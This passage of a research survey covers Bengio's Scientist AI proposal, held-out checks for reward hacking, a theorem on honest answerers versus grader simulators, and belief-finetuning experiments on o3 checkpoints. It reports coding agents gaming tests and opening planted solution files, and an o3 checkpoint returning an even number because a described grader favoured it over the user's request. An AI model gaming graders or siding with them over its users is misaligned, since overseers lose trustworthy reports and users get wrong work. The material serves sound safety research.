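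Most interesting statements would then appear in the data only as things people said. For each of them, training adds a *latent variable*, a quantity the model has to infer because the data doesn't record it directly. If the record is "author A wrote X", the possible explanations must include "X is true", along with others such as "A wants to sell something". A second model, the *Explainer*, proposes the explanations, and the Predictor gives each one a probability.

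The target for these probabilities is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that the data support. It starts from a prior, P₀, which favours theories with short descriptions, and takes the whole dataset D into account. For a statement y in a context x, it is

P(y | x, D) = P₀(y, x and D) / P₀(x and D)

Training minimises a measure of distance from this target that is zero only if every answer matches it. The posterior can still be wrong about the world if the data are poor or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it follows from the data and the prior without any strategy, so an honest answer can still be mistaken.

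### A disputed health claim

Suppose a company advertises that its herbal tea prevents colds. A thousand web pages repeat the claim and 50 deny it. The data also include measurements from a trial in which tea drinkers caught about as many colds as other people.

A model that imitates the web pages will say that the tea works about 95% of the time, because 1,000 of the 1,050 pages say so. The Predictor should instead ask why the pages say it. The numbers here are invented, but they show the reasoning:

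- Before seeing any evidence, the chance that such a tea works is 30%.
- The pages copied the advertisement. The company would have run it with a probability of 90% if the tea worked and 60% if it didn't.
- The denials are equally likely either way.
- The trial result is eight times as probable if the tea doesn't work.

The odds that the tea works are then

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.6) × (1 / 8) ≈ 0.08

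which is a probability of about 7%. Without the trial, it would be 39%. If someone asks for the probability that a randomly chosen page recommends the tea, the Predictor should still answer 95%. It has learned what people say, but gives that answer only to a question about what people say.

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. Each new page should teach the Predictor more about the people who write such things, without necessarily making it believe them. But that depends on the Predictor recognising that the pages are not independent. If it treated the thousand pages in the tea example as independent evidence, each only 2% more likely to appear if the tea works, together they would multiply the odds that it works by 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 400 million. The Predictor would then be practically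 certain that the tea works, despite the trial. Attaching a source to each claim makes it possible for the Predictor to detect the copying, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### The accuracy argument

Bengio and colleagues argue in four steps that the Predictor would be accurate:

1. **The records are true.** "Source S said X" is true even if X is false, so the data provide a consistent target. This assumes that the rewriting makes few mistakes, that the data are informative and nobody has selected them to mislead, and that the model can express a correct theory of the world.
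2. **Explaining what people say requires estimates of what is true.** This assumes that facts about the world usually explain the records better than a list of who said what. It also assumes that "X is true" keeps its intended meaning on subjects where the data contain no verified facts.
3. **The Predictor approaches the posterior.** This assumes enough data and computing power, and that training brings the answers close to the target on nearly all the questions people will ask.
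4. **Confident mistakes become rare.** This follows from the assumption in step 3.

A confident mistake here is an answer that is much more certain than the posterior. Under one setting, an answer is a confident mistake if it is above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Any such answer is off by more than five percentage points, and by the assumption in step 3, errors of this size become rare.

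Only Step 2 separates truth from what people say. Step 1 creates two ways of writing things down, but a model could use both correctly while taking "X is true" to mean that people accept X.

### Who certifies the facts?

So far, contextualization has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. After Bengio's talk, an audience member asked how the system would decide what is true, given how much of the training data comes from the internet. Bengio replied that it would use the factual form only for data known to be true, and otherwise record who made the statement and where.

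This spares developers from ruling on every dispute, but they must still decide what counts as known. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. The formal paper, however, counts people's statements of scientific theories as communication acts, so that the model doesn't have to accept the current consensus. Where developers draw this line matters a lot for health claims.

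A false record in the factual form can badly distort the Predictor's answers, because the mathematics treats every record as certainly true. Suppose the tea company invented the only trial, with a result eight times as probable if the tea works as if it doesn't. Recording the trial as a measurement would raise the answer from 39% to 84%. If it were instead recorded as something the company said, the Predictor could still assign some probability to the company having made it up. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and suggest checking the data and withholding answers when in doubt. They do not rule out attacks on the rewriting software.

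Some sentences may be neither true nor false. "Red is the best color" expresses a preference, and philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues reply that it is still a fact that someone said "torture is wrong", so the data can include the sentence without settling that debate. Their accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

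### Does "true" keep its meaning?

Outside mathematics and science, the factual form would be rare in the training records, so it might not carry over to subjects where nobody has verified anything. Bengio and colleagues reply that the model would use the form on every subject, because whenever someone claims X, "X is true" is one of the explanations it must consider. They also expect the surrounding evidence to fix the variable's meaning. The variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and the reliability of different sources, and a variable with a strange meaning would explain all this less simply.

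But the most worrying alternative is an ordinary one, "informed people would accept X." It also survives paraphrase and translation, and it fits the verified facts because informed people generally accept those. This is another form of the human simulator from the vault example. Farquhar and colleagues had a similar doubt about contrast-consistent search, because a coherent person's beliefs also pass tests of logical consistency.

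The best reply is that beliefs usually have causes in the world. A single fact can explain what many unrelated people say, whereas a model without that fact needs a separate explanation for each person's claim. This reply is convincing for the weather, because people in Montreal say it rained when it did. It is less convincing for the tea, because the advertisement explains the web pages whether or not the tea works. In such cases, people's claims are weak evidence of the truth, so the Predictor should give an uncertain answer unless it has other evidence.

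The training objective excludes a model that reports what people accept only if the assumption about language holds. Only the posterior has a loss of zero, but it gives a probability to a variable *named* "the tea prevents colds", and only that assumption makes the variable refer to the tea rather than to opinions about it. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows why correct training labels may not be enough.

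When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this one. He has arguments that the meaning of the latent variables should not drift, but said he could not completely rule out drift. He suggested testing whether the meanings match those in a normal language model. Such a test could expose a bizarre meaning, but it might miss a variable that tracks whether people accept a claim rather than whether it is true, because a normal model also learned its meanings from what people write.

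Bengio claims that with enough data and computing power, the Predictor's confident answers can be trusted. It may still fail to reveal something it has inferred, so he does not claim to have fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer should help because it states the reasons behind an answer in ordinary language, and those reasons affect the answer. But Bengio concedes that a network might still contain information it can't put into words.

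### No feedback from the effects of an answer

*Consequence invariance* requires that nothing in training reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. This is meant to remove any incentive for self-confirming predictions. In LawZero's example of such a prediction, a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

The dataset is therefore fixed before training begins. Developers are not allowed to choose between saved versions of the Predictor based on their accuracy after release, because a version might have become accurate by influencing events. They can add later observations to the data for a new training run. Unlike an oracle trained by erasure, the current Predictor does not learn from any of the answers it gives in use.

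The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, so training would include questions such as "What would be the probability of Y if the system answered q?" Fornasiere and colleagues link this idea to the 2017 proposal for counterfactual oracles and say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

Separate code, called the *scaffold*, then looks for a self-confirming answer, such as the forecast of 10.5 for the company with an unread profit of 6. If there are several, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the one with the least predicted harm. Heitzig would instead report a set of values.

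Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider all swaps of possible futures that change neither the past nor the prior probabilities. A Predictor is invariant if swapping both the question and the possible futures leaves its answers unchanged. The posterior has this property, and training must not favour one Predictor over its swapped counterpart.

In one example, a marker on a line moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor's published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any forecast in this range is self-confirming, so a Predictor could use its forecasts to steer the marker to +5. But swapping left and right changes nothing in the prior, so an invariant Predictor that forecasts 70% at +3 must forecast 30% at −3. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5 from both places, because that would require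 forecasts above 50% at both.

The condition does not rule out steering towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves that behaviour unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the protection's strength depends on how many suitable symmetries the real world has.

### The safety argument

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a *guardrail*. It compares the predicted chance of a specified harm if it releases the answer with the chance if it withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer.

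A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it raises the odds of the specified harm above a set limit despite the guardrail. The argument that training is unlikely to produce one has three steps:

1. **The harm requires coordination.** The guardrail would have to let through many answers that together make the harm possible. This assumes a kind of harm that isolated mistakes are unlikely to cause.
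2. **Dangerous Predictors are rare.** Group all possible Predictors by their loss, the measured distance from the posterior. Before training, the dangerous share of each group is at most R. The argument assumes that R is tiny.
3. **Training does not seek them out.** Without feedback from consequences, training could favour dangerous Predictors only through accidental correlations. This assumes that it multiplies their share of any group by no more than a modest factor, C.

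The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is therefore at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the limit is 100%, so it is no help. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice. They must also assume that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, because many individually acceptable answers might add up to a serious risk.

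To show how small R might be, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, with 100 guardrail errors for each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

But without independence, the share could be far larger. If one Predictor in a million had learned a wrong meaning of "harm" that caused all 10,000 errors, R would be at least about one in a million. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a meaning would generally conflict with paraphrases and contradictions, and that training penalises these conflicts. This reply depends on the same assumption about meaning as the accuracy argument.

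The safety argument also covers only the specified harm, so a Predictor that gives the popular answer to every disputed health question may be wrong very often without counting as dangerous.

### The ideal posterior and a real network

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over so many statements, so a trained network can only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues say that more computation should reduce the error and that users can allow for any error that remains. If an answer is within δ of the posterior and lies between l + δ and h − δ, the posterior lies between l and h.

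This margin matters most for rare harms. With δ = 0.03, the posterior could be as high as 3% even when the answer is zero. A guardrail that must keep a risk below 1% would then have to block everything. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work.

The design also calls for a new network instead of an existing language model. Fornasiere and colleagues see an advantage in starting from random settings, because a random network is very unlikely to have coherent goals. But training a large model from scratch is expensive. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of his April 2026 podcast interview with Bengio, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model to rival the leading companies' would cost billions.

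Bengio replies that the method can reuse most existing data and training techniques, and need not cost more than ordinary training at the same scale. Wiblin doubted that it would also produce more capable models, because if it did, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that companies were focused on small improvements to keep up with their rivals, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late. Bengio thinks the stakes justify trying it without a guarantee of success, and he expects the guardrail to be useful before a complete system exists.

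### No published test so far

LawZero has not published an experimental test of the Predictor. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed only one experimental paper, about whether language models can detect changes to their own activations. LawZero's July 2026 press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, says that the safety case rests on assumptions and that the team has proposed experiments to test them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

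Some of the proposed experiments would not require a full-scale system. Researchers could train an existing language model further on contextualized data and compare it with an ordinary one. They could also ask pairs of questions that differ only in form, such as whether the tea prevents colds and whether a health page says it does. Other tests would check whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

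To test the safety argument, researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. To test the accuracy argument, they could best ask about popular misconceptions for which the training data contain no correction in the factual form but enough indirect evidence to work out the truth. A model that reports what people accept would get those questions wrong.

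## Held-out verification: a check the training never uses

A held-out check is a test of correctness that developers never use as a training reward. They reward the answerer using one check, hold back a second, better one, and compare the two scores. The experiments proposed for Scientist AI also need to hold something back, because a question about a popular misconception tests the Predictor only if the correction stays out of its training data. The other schemes try to build a reward that false answers cannot earn, while held-out verification measures how much any faults in the reward matter.

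The procedure has four steps:

1. Developers choose tasks that they can check in two ways. The first check must be cheap, because software applies it to every answer in training. The second can be slow, because it only has to cover a few hundred answers.
2. They train the answerer with the first check as the reward.
3. At intervals, they give the answerer questions from outside the training set and apply both checks to the same answers.
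4. They subtract the second score from the first.

If V is the share of answers that pass the visible check and H the share that pass the held-out check, the gap is V − H. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to coding agents, which write and revise programs on their own. Its 30 tasks range from writing a program that reads a common data format to writing an operating-system kernel. For a database, the visible tests cover each type of query separately, while the hidden tests combine several types in one query. The written specification requires both, so a program that meets it has a gap of zero.

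All the agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was between 43 and 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000.

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. A programmer who tries to meet the specification but makes mistakes when combining features would also have a positive gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill.

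The change in the gap during training is easier to interpret. With 0 for the start and 1 for the end, it is

(V₁ − H₁) − (V₀ − H₀)

If the second check is simply harder, much of that difference is already there at the start and cancels out. The remainder more closely reflects how far the answerer has learned the first check instead of the task, which is what developers want to measure.

### Why the reward cannot expose its own mistakes

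Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a grader that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, but correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers replace right ones among those the grader accepts. The right side is the correctness gained because the grader accepts more answers overall.

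Researchers tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the grader checked only part of each answer.

| | Accepted by the grader | Wrong, as a share of accepted answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 69.5% | 56.2% | 30.5% |
| After 20 rounds | 99.4% | 97.8% | 2.2% |

Anyone who saw only the reward would have called this run a success, and Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the training could not have shown otherwise. Two worlds could have the same grader, with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. The grader gives the same scores in both, so the model goes through the same updates and leaves the same record, and no analysis of that record can tell the two worlds apart. Ruling one out takes information from outside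 the record, such as knowledge of the task or a held-out check.

The size of the collapse depends on how the researchers set up the experiment. Before reward training, they trained the model on a mixture of examples that included wrong answers of the kind the grader accepts, after which 39.1% of its answers were of this kind. The fall from 30.5% to 2.2% therefore shows how far a faulty reward can push a model that already makes the rewarded mistake, but not how often ordinary training leads to such a collapse. The direction was the same in all five repetitions and with a second starting mixture.

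### EvilGenie: how good are hidden tests?

A gap between the two checks is only as informative as the second check. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) examined how well hidden software tests detect reward hacking. They hid 30% of the tests (at most ten) for each of 154 hard programming problems and gave three commercial coding agents the problems with the remaining tests. People then reviewed the suspicious submissions.

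Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks. Three were heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed a rare case. If heuristics count as correct detections, a little over a quarter of the alarms were false.

The hidden tests also missed some wrong solutions. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code submitted six heuristic solutions that passed every visible test, and the hidden tests caught three. This is not surprising with so few tests, since a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests. Another 24 of Claude Code's heuristic solutions failed the visible tests as well, so a search limited to programs that passed every visible test would not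 have counted them.

Language models that read the submitted code did better. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the reviewers looked mainly at submissions that a model or an automatic test had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so they could have missed a wrong solution that got past every method.

Gabor and colleagues tested finished agents and did no training themselves. Their results are about the quality of hidden tests and don't show how a gap develops while a model learns.

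### Weak and strong graders in medicine and science

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracks the gap during training on open-ended questions. Each question has a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. A grader model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total is the reward.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on medical and science questions, with one run using a weak grader and another using a strong grader for each subject. The held-out check was a panel of three leading models from different companies, which never contributed to the reward. The weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in each subject.

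At each checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. They then counted the ones that all three panel members rejected.

| Run | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21%, no upward trend |
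| Science, strong grader | 19–28%, no upward trend |

So with the weak grader, most of the credit the model gained late in training was credit that no panel member would have given. These shares are low estimates because a criterion counted only if the panel was unanimous.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though its training reward was highest at or near the end. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. The team ran each combination only once, so another run might well peak at a different step.

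### A faulty reward that did little harm

The evidence is mixed. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained pairs of small coding models that differed only in the tests used to compute the reward. One model in each pair was trained on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on a set of about 105 extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Yet on held-out tasks, scored with the extra tests, the model trained on the extra tests was only 0.20 points ahead, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75.

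The original tests rewarded some real mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 answers in the main experiment that earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and found that about 48% were actually wrong programs. But this kind of answer was as common at the start of training as later, and untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model was already making, without teaching it to make more. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer runs could give different results.

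*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why one faulty reward ruined a model and another did almost nothing. The model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, by naming the features of the request that determined the decision. Software can work out these features exactly, so the researchers had the true score of every answer, which is very rare. They trained the model with the exact score and with several degraded versions of it. Before any training, they also measured how often each version gave the higher score to the worse of two explanations.

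| Training reward | Worse explanation preferred | True score after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | 0.871 (average of two runs) |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 3.0% | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Ignores irrelevant features in the answer | 20.8% | 0.667 |
| Checks only "allow" or "block" | 50.4% | 0.714 |

In the third row, the training reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell. In the last row, nearly every answer soon received the maximum reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The reward in the second row was also wrong, but it usually ranked the better answer higher. That is enough for training methods such as GRPO, which compare answers to the same question.

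So a second check can also be useful before training starts, to help choose the first, though it gives only a rough forecast. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and settings, the reward in the third row was harmful every time, but the amount of damage varied too much to predict.

### Watching

A held-out check is safest when developers look at the result and change nothing in response. Its main limit is then the number of answers it covers. If 1% of answers are failures, the chance of seeing none among n independent answers is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Developers therefore need that many answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a failure rate of 0.1%, they need 2,995.

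These figures assume that the check catches every failure. If it catches only half, as the hidden tests did with Claude Code's heuristics, the number of answers needed for a 1% failure rate rises from 299 to 598. A clean result also doesn't rule out rarer failures. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 299 answers have a 22% chance of containing none.

### Stopping and choosing

Developers can also end a training run when the held-out score starts to fall. In the experiments on majority voting, true labels for 1% of the problems were enough to find a good stopping point. Stopping this way uses the held-out check only lightly, but the score at that point is no longer unbiased, because developers chose the point for its high score.

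The effect is stronger when they compare many checkpoints and keep the best. Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and developers test each on 400 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 100 such scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore appears to be about 6 points better than it is.

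| Equally good checkpoints compared | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 8.1 points |

The gap then looks about 6 points smaller than it is, because developers subtract the inflated score. Real checkpoints from a single run tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the inflation. If the correlation between their scores is 0.9, the inflation for 100 checkpoints is only about 2 points. Testing the winning checkpoint on a fresh set of questions removes the bias altogether, but developers have to write those questions.

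Statisticians know this as the danger of testing many hypotheses on one sample. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) recalls a cartoon in which scientists test jelly beans of different colours for a link with acne until one colour shows one by chance. The danger grows when each test depends on earlier results, as it does when developers see a score, adjust the training and try again. According to *The Generic Holdout*, n samples can support exponentially many questions fixed in advance, but only about n questions if each depends on the previous answers. Hardt and his co-authors designed a procedure that raises this to about n² by revealing little about the held-out data, so analysts have less chance to adapt to its random patterns.

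Using a check to choose among finished models still weakens the check much less than training on it does. An analogy in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows why. Bob is looking for a French speaker. If he asks people to translate a phrase until someone can, he will probably find one. If he puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say the phrase in French, the next passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT and claims the money. Choosing among finished models is like asking around, while training on the check is like putting up the poster, because training rewards any method of passing.

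A model that passes the held-out check is still likely to be misaligned if very few of the candidates are aligned. If 1% of the candidates are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. If an aligned model is twenty times as likely to pass, the chance is 17%.

### Feeding the check back into the reward

A better check can also improve the training itself. Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers and trained the model away from the wrong ones. Starting from the same model that had collapsed to 2.2% correctness, they reached 97.2% by auditing every accepted answer and 95.2% by auditing a quarter of them, about 72 answers per run.

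On this evidence, developers with a few reliable audits would be foolish to use them only for monitoring. But an audit used in training is no longer a held-out check. The audits in this experiment were always right, so they added no errors for the model to learn. Human auditors or a stronger grading model would make some mistakes, and the reward would include them. The old gap would shrink whether the answers had become correct or merely satisfied both checks, and developers would need a third check to tell which had happened.

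A reply to the post about Bob, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, treats this as a separate choice for each check. What developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. A check that is easy to run and replace is a good candidate for the reward, while a slow, independent one, such as a laboratory result, is probably more useful held out.

### What two checks can miss together

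The held-out check compares answers with a separate record, which can also be wrong. In the flood-report example, suppose the developers hold back a newspaper's list of late reports for this check. If the newspaper copied the same outdated web page, both checks mark the false answer "no" as correct, and the gap between their scores is zero.

If the two checks share some errors, the gap between their pass rates is smaller than the first check's overstatement of correctness. Suppose 20% of an answerer's replies are wrong but pass the first check, and the second check also accepts 60% of these. If both checks accept every correct reply, the gap is 8 points, although the first check overstates correctness by 20. Testing more questions would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not move it closer to 20 points.

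Two checks are likely to share errors when they come from the same source. In EvilGenie, nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests. Some accepted only one of several valid outputs, and others contradicted the problem statement. The hidden tests were a random sample from the same collection, so they could easily have the same faults.

In the rubric study, the medical model trained with the strong grader kept improving on HealthBench until training ended. But when the three panel models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness and 0.85 points lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the weight in the training rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. HealthBench has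 a similar, though weaker, imbalance, so it was a poor check for this fault. The panel models may have biases, such as a preference for short answers. Still, the trained model's answers probably became less accurate while its scores rose on two sets of rubrics.

Even with two flawless checks, developers can't tell what an answerer aims at. In the flood-report example, one answerer aims at the truth, one at the record and one at the score. When the record is right and the software works, all three pass both checks equally often. An answerer's pass rates on the two checks can differ only if the checks sometimes disagree, so equal pass rates are no evidence about which of the three the developers have trained.

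Researchers can create such a disagreement on purpose. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed a file with the solution where a model playing a game could find it, and had software record whether the model opened it. Averaged over 12 models, the file was opened in 12.7% of trials. A copied solution is correct and would pass any hidden test of the answer, so only the record of the model's actions could reveal the copying. The method covers only shortcuts that its designers planted, on tasks with known solutions. For questions that nobody can check even once, developers have no second score and no safe way to create a disagreement.

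## Whether the trained model aims at truth or at its grader

If the grader's verdict matches the truth on every question used in training and in held-out checks, neither the rewards nor the checks can show which of the two a model aims at. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that perfect marks can establish little about what a model aims at. In July, researchers at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed to match.

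### Truthfulness and honesty

Friedl and colleagues give an example of two football referees who have to judge whether a player is offside. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he repeats one of their wrong calls. He is honest but not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. The second has linesmen who are always right, but he is convinced that someone has bribed them, so he disallows a valid goal. He is honest too, and his call is false only because his belief about the linesmen is false.

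To be honest, an answer only has to be the most probable one in the answerer's own model of the world, even if the answerer isn't confident in it. For example, an answerer that assigns 60% to sunshine, 20% to rain and 20% to fog is honest if it says the sun is shining. "Belief" here means only a probability in such a model.

Developers can reward true answers where they know the truth, but they have no list of the model's beliefs to compare its answers with. During training they may not need one, because a model rewarded for true answers does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely. Similarly, a referee who is rewarded for every call that an infallible video review confirms does best by calling what he thinks most likely, however mistaken he is. Friedl and his co-authors also prove that if an answerer's observations are enough to determine the right answer, there is a level of capability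 above which its best guess is always right, so honest and truthful answers are the same.

Once training ends, a model usually receives nothing for correct answers, so training has to produce a model that stays honest without a reward. Proper scoring rules do not address this problem, because they assume a forecaster who wants a high score and make honesty the way to get one. Auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid work similarly. Bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them, because the winner actually receives it.

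### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns an *evaluator*, which may be a person or a program. It works out its own best guess from what it can observe, and the answerer earns 1 for giving the same answer and 0 for any other. Training covers certain circumstances, such as weather reports from one country. The answerer may later meet others, such as reports from a station with a jammed wind gauge. There are four conditions:

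1. Training rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess.
2. That guess is right in all the training circumstances.
3. It is wrong in some circumstances outside training.
4. Training is *indifferent* between all answerers that earn the highest possible reward in training. For all the developers know, it might produce any of them.

Training may then produce an evaluation simulator, which predicts the evaluator's guess, instead of an honest answerer.

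The proof fits in a small table. An engineer labels programs, which come in three kinds, and training includes only the first two. We assume the answerer can recognise all three.

| Program | Engineer's label | Honest answerer | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (in training) | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious fault (in training) | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| Subtle fault (not in training) | correct | faulty | correct |

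The simulator scores 1, the maximum, on every training program, so by condition 4 training may produce it. When it later meets a program with a subtle fault, it calls the program correct, although it has all it needs to work out that it is faulty.

The argument relies mainly on condition 4. If training might return any answerer with perfect marks, it might return a simulator, since the table shows that a simulator gets perfect marks. The condition also depends on what the developers know. A training method that leans strongly towards honest answers still counts as indifferent if nobody has established that it does.

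A companion theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training, and does not assume indifference. It applies only if the mistakes are *learnable*, meaning that the most probable verdict sometimes differs from the most probable truth. Suppose the engineer mislabels a random 10% of programs. An answerer that is 80% sure a program is correct expects the label "correct" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so its honest answer still has the best chance of a reward. Suppose instead that the engineer approves every program with tidy comments. An answerer that finds a fault in a tidy program can earn the reward only by calling it correct, so every answerer that does as well as possible is dishonest.

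This second result assumes that the answer changes nothing else that the reward depends on, so it doesn't cover self-confirming forecasts or arguments that persuade the evaluator. Both theorems assume that the developers and the answerer divide the world into the same variables, and that each question names exactly one of them. Friedl and colleagues also apply their results to Scientist AI, but this assumption sets aside one of that proposal's hardest problems, which is whether "true" keeps its meaning.

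### Which evidence escapes the theorem

A better evaluator does not, on its own, remove the ambiguity. If a team with better tools replaces the engineer, training can include the subtle faults, and a model that simulates the engineer will lose marks on them, but one that simulates the team will not. Only an evaluator that is right everywhere, both in training and outside it, would remove the ambiguity. More test questions of the same kinds do not help either, because a model that aims at truth and one that simulates its evaluator give the same answers to all of them.

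Evidence about the training algorithm would help, such as a demonstration that a model which already understands programs learns to report faults more easily than it learns to imitate an engineer. Training would then favour reporting faults. Evidence from inside the model would also help, because the theorem mainly concerns feedback based only on behaviour, and the paper that proves it suggests using internal evidence in training. The theorem therefore doesn't count against contrast-consistent search, which reads a model's activations, although the experiments with planted opinions still do.

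Observing the model on questions where the truth and the grader's verdict differ would also help. When nobody can check the answers, researchers do not know which questions those are. But they can change what the model believes about the grader's verdict and see whether its answers change too.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A reward-seeking model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, so earning high rewards does not by itself make a model reward-seeking. A model counts as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or to avoid retraining.

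One way to test whether a model aims at its grader is to describe a grader in the prompt that rewards something other than what the user asked for. In one such test, a user asked for an odd number, and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late training checkpoint of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, returned 4. Other models recognised such prompts as a trap, and some sided with the user or the developer because they expected the real graders to reward that. The test can't distinguish these models from ones that aim to serve the user.

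Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore put the belief into the model by further training, a technique known as synthetic document finetuning:

1. They describe a fictional world in which, for instance, OpenAI's automated grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones.
2. A language model expands this into about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how an AI behaves, since the model might simply imitate that.
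3. One copy of the model trains on these documents. Another copy trains on a matching set in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Both copies do the same tasks, with no mention of the documents, and software counts how often each style appears.

Let f be a style, G the grader and D the other party. The grader gap is

rate of f when (G wants f, D wants the opposite) − rate of f when (G wants the opposite, D wants f)

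A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The method depends on the two parties having opposed preferences. In a preliminary version, the documents described only one party, and the method failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account for OpenAI's blog, adds that documents about one preference may also make that style come to mind more easily. When the documents describe opposed preferences, both copies of the model learn about both styles.

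### What the checkpoints did

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one o3 training run for capabilities, with no safety training. The researchers tested three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which meant retraining each checkpoint 36 times. On average across 14 coding tasks, the checkpoints sided with the grader over each of the other parties, and the gap grew during training. The gaps among the other three parties changed comparatively little.

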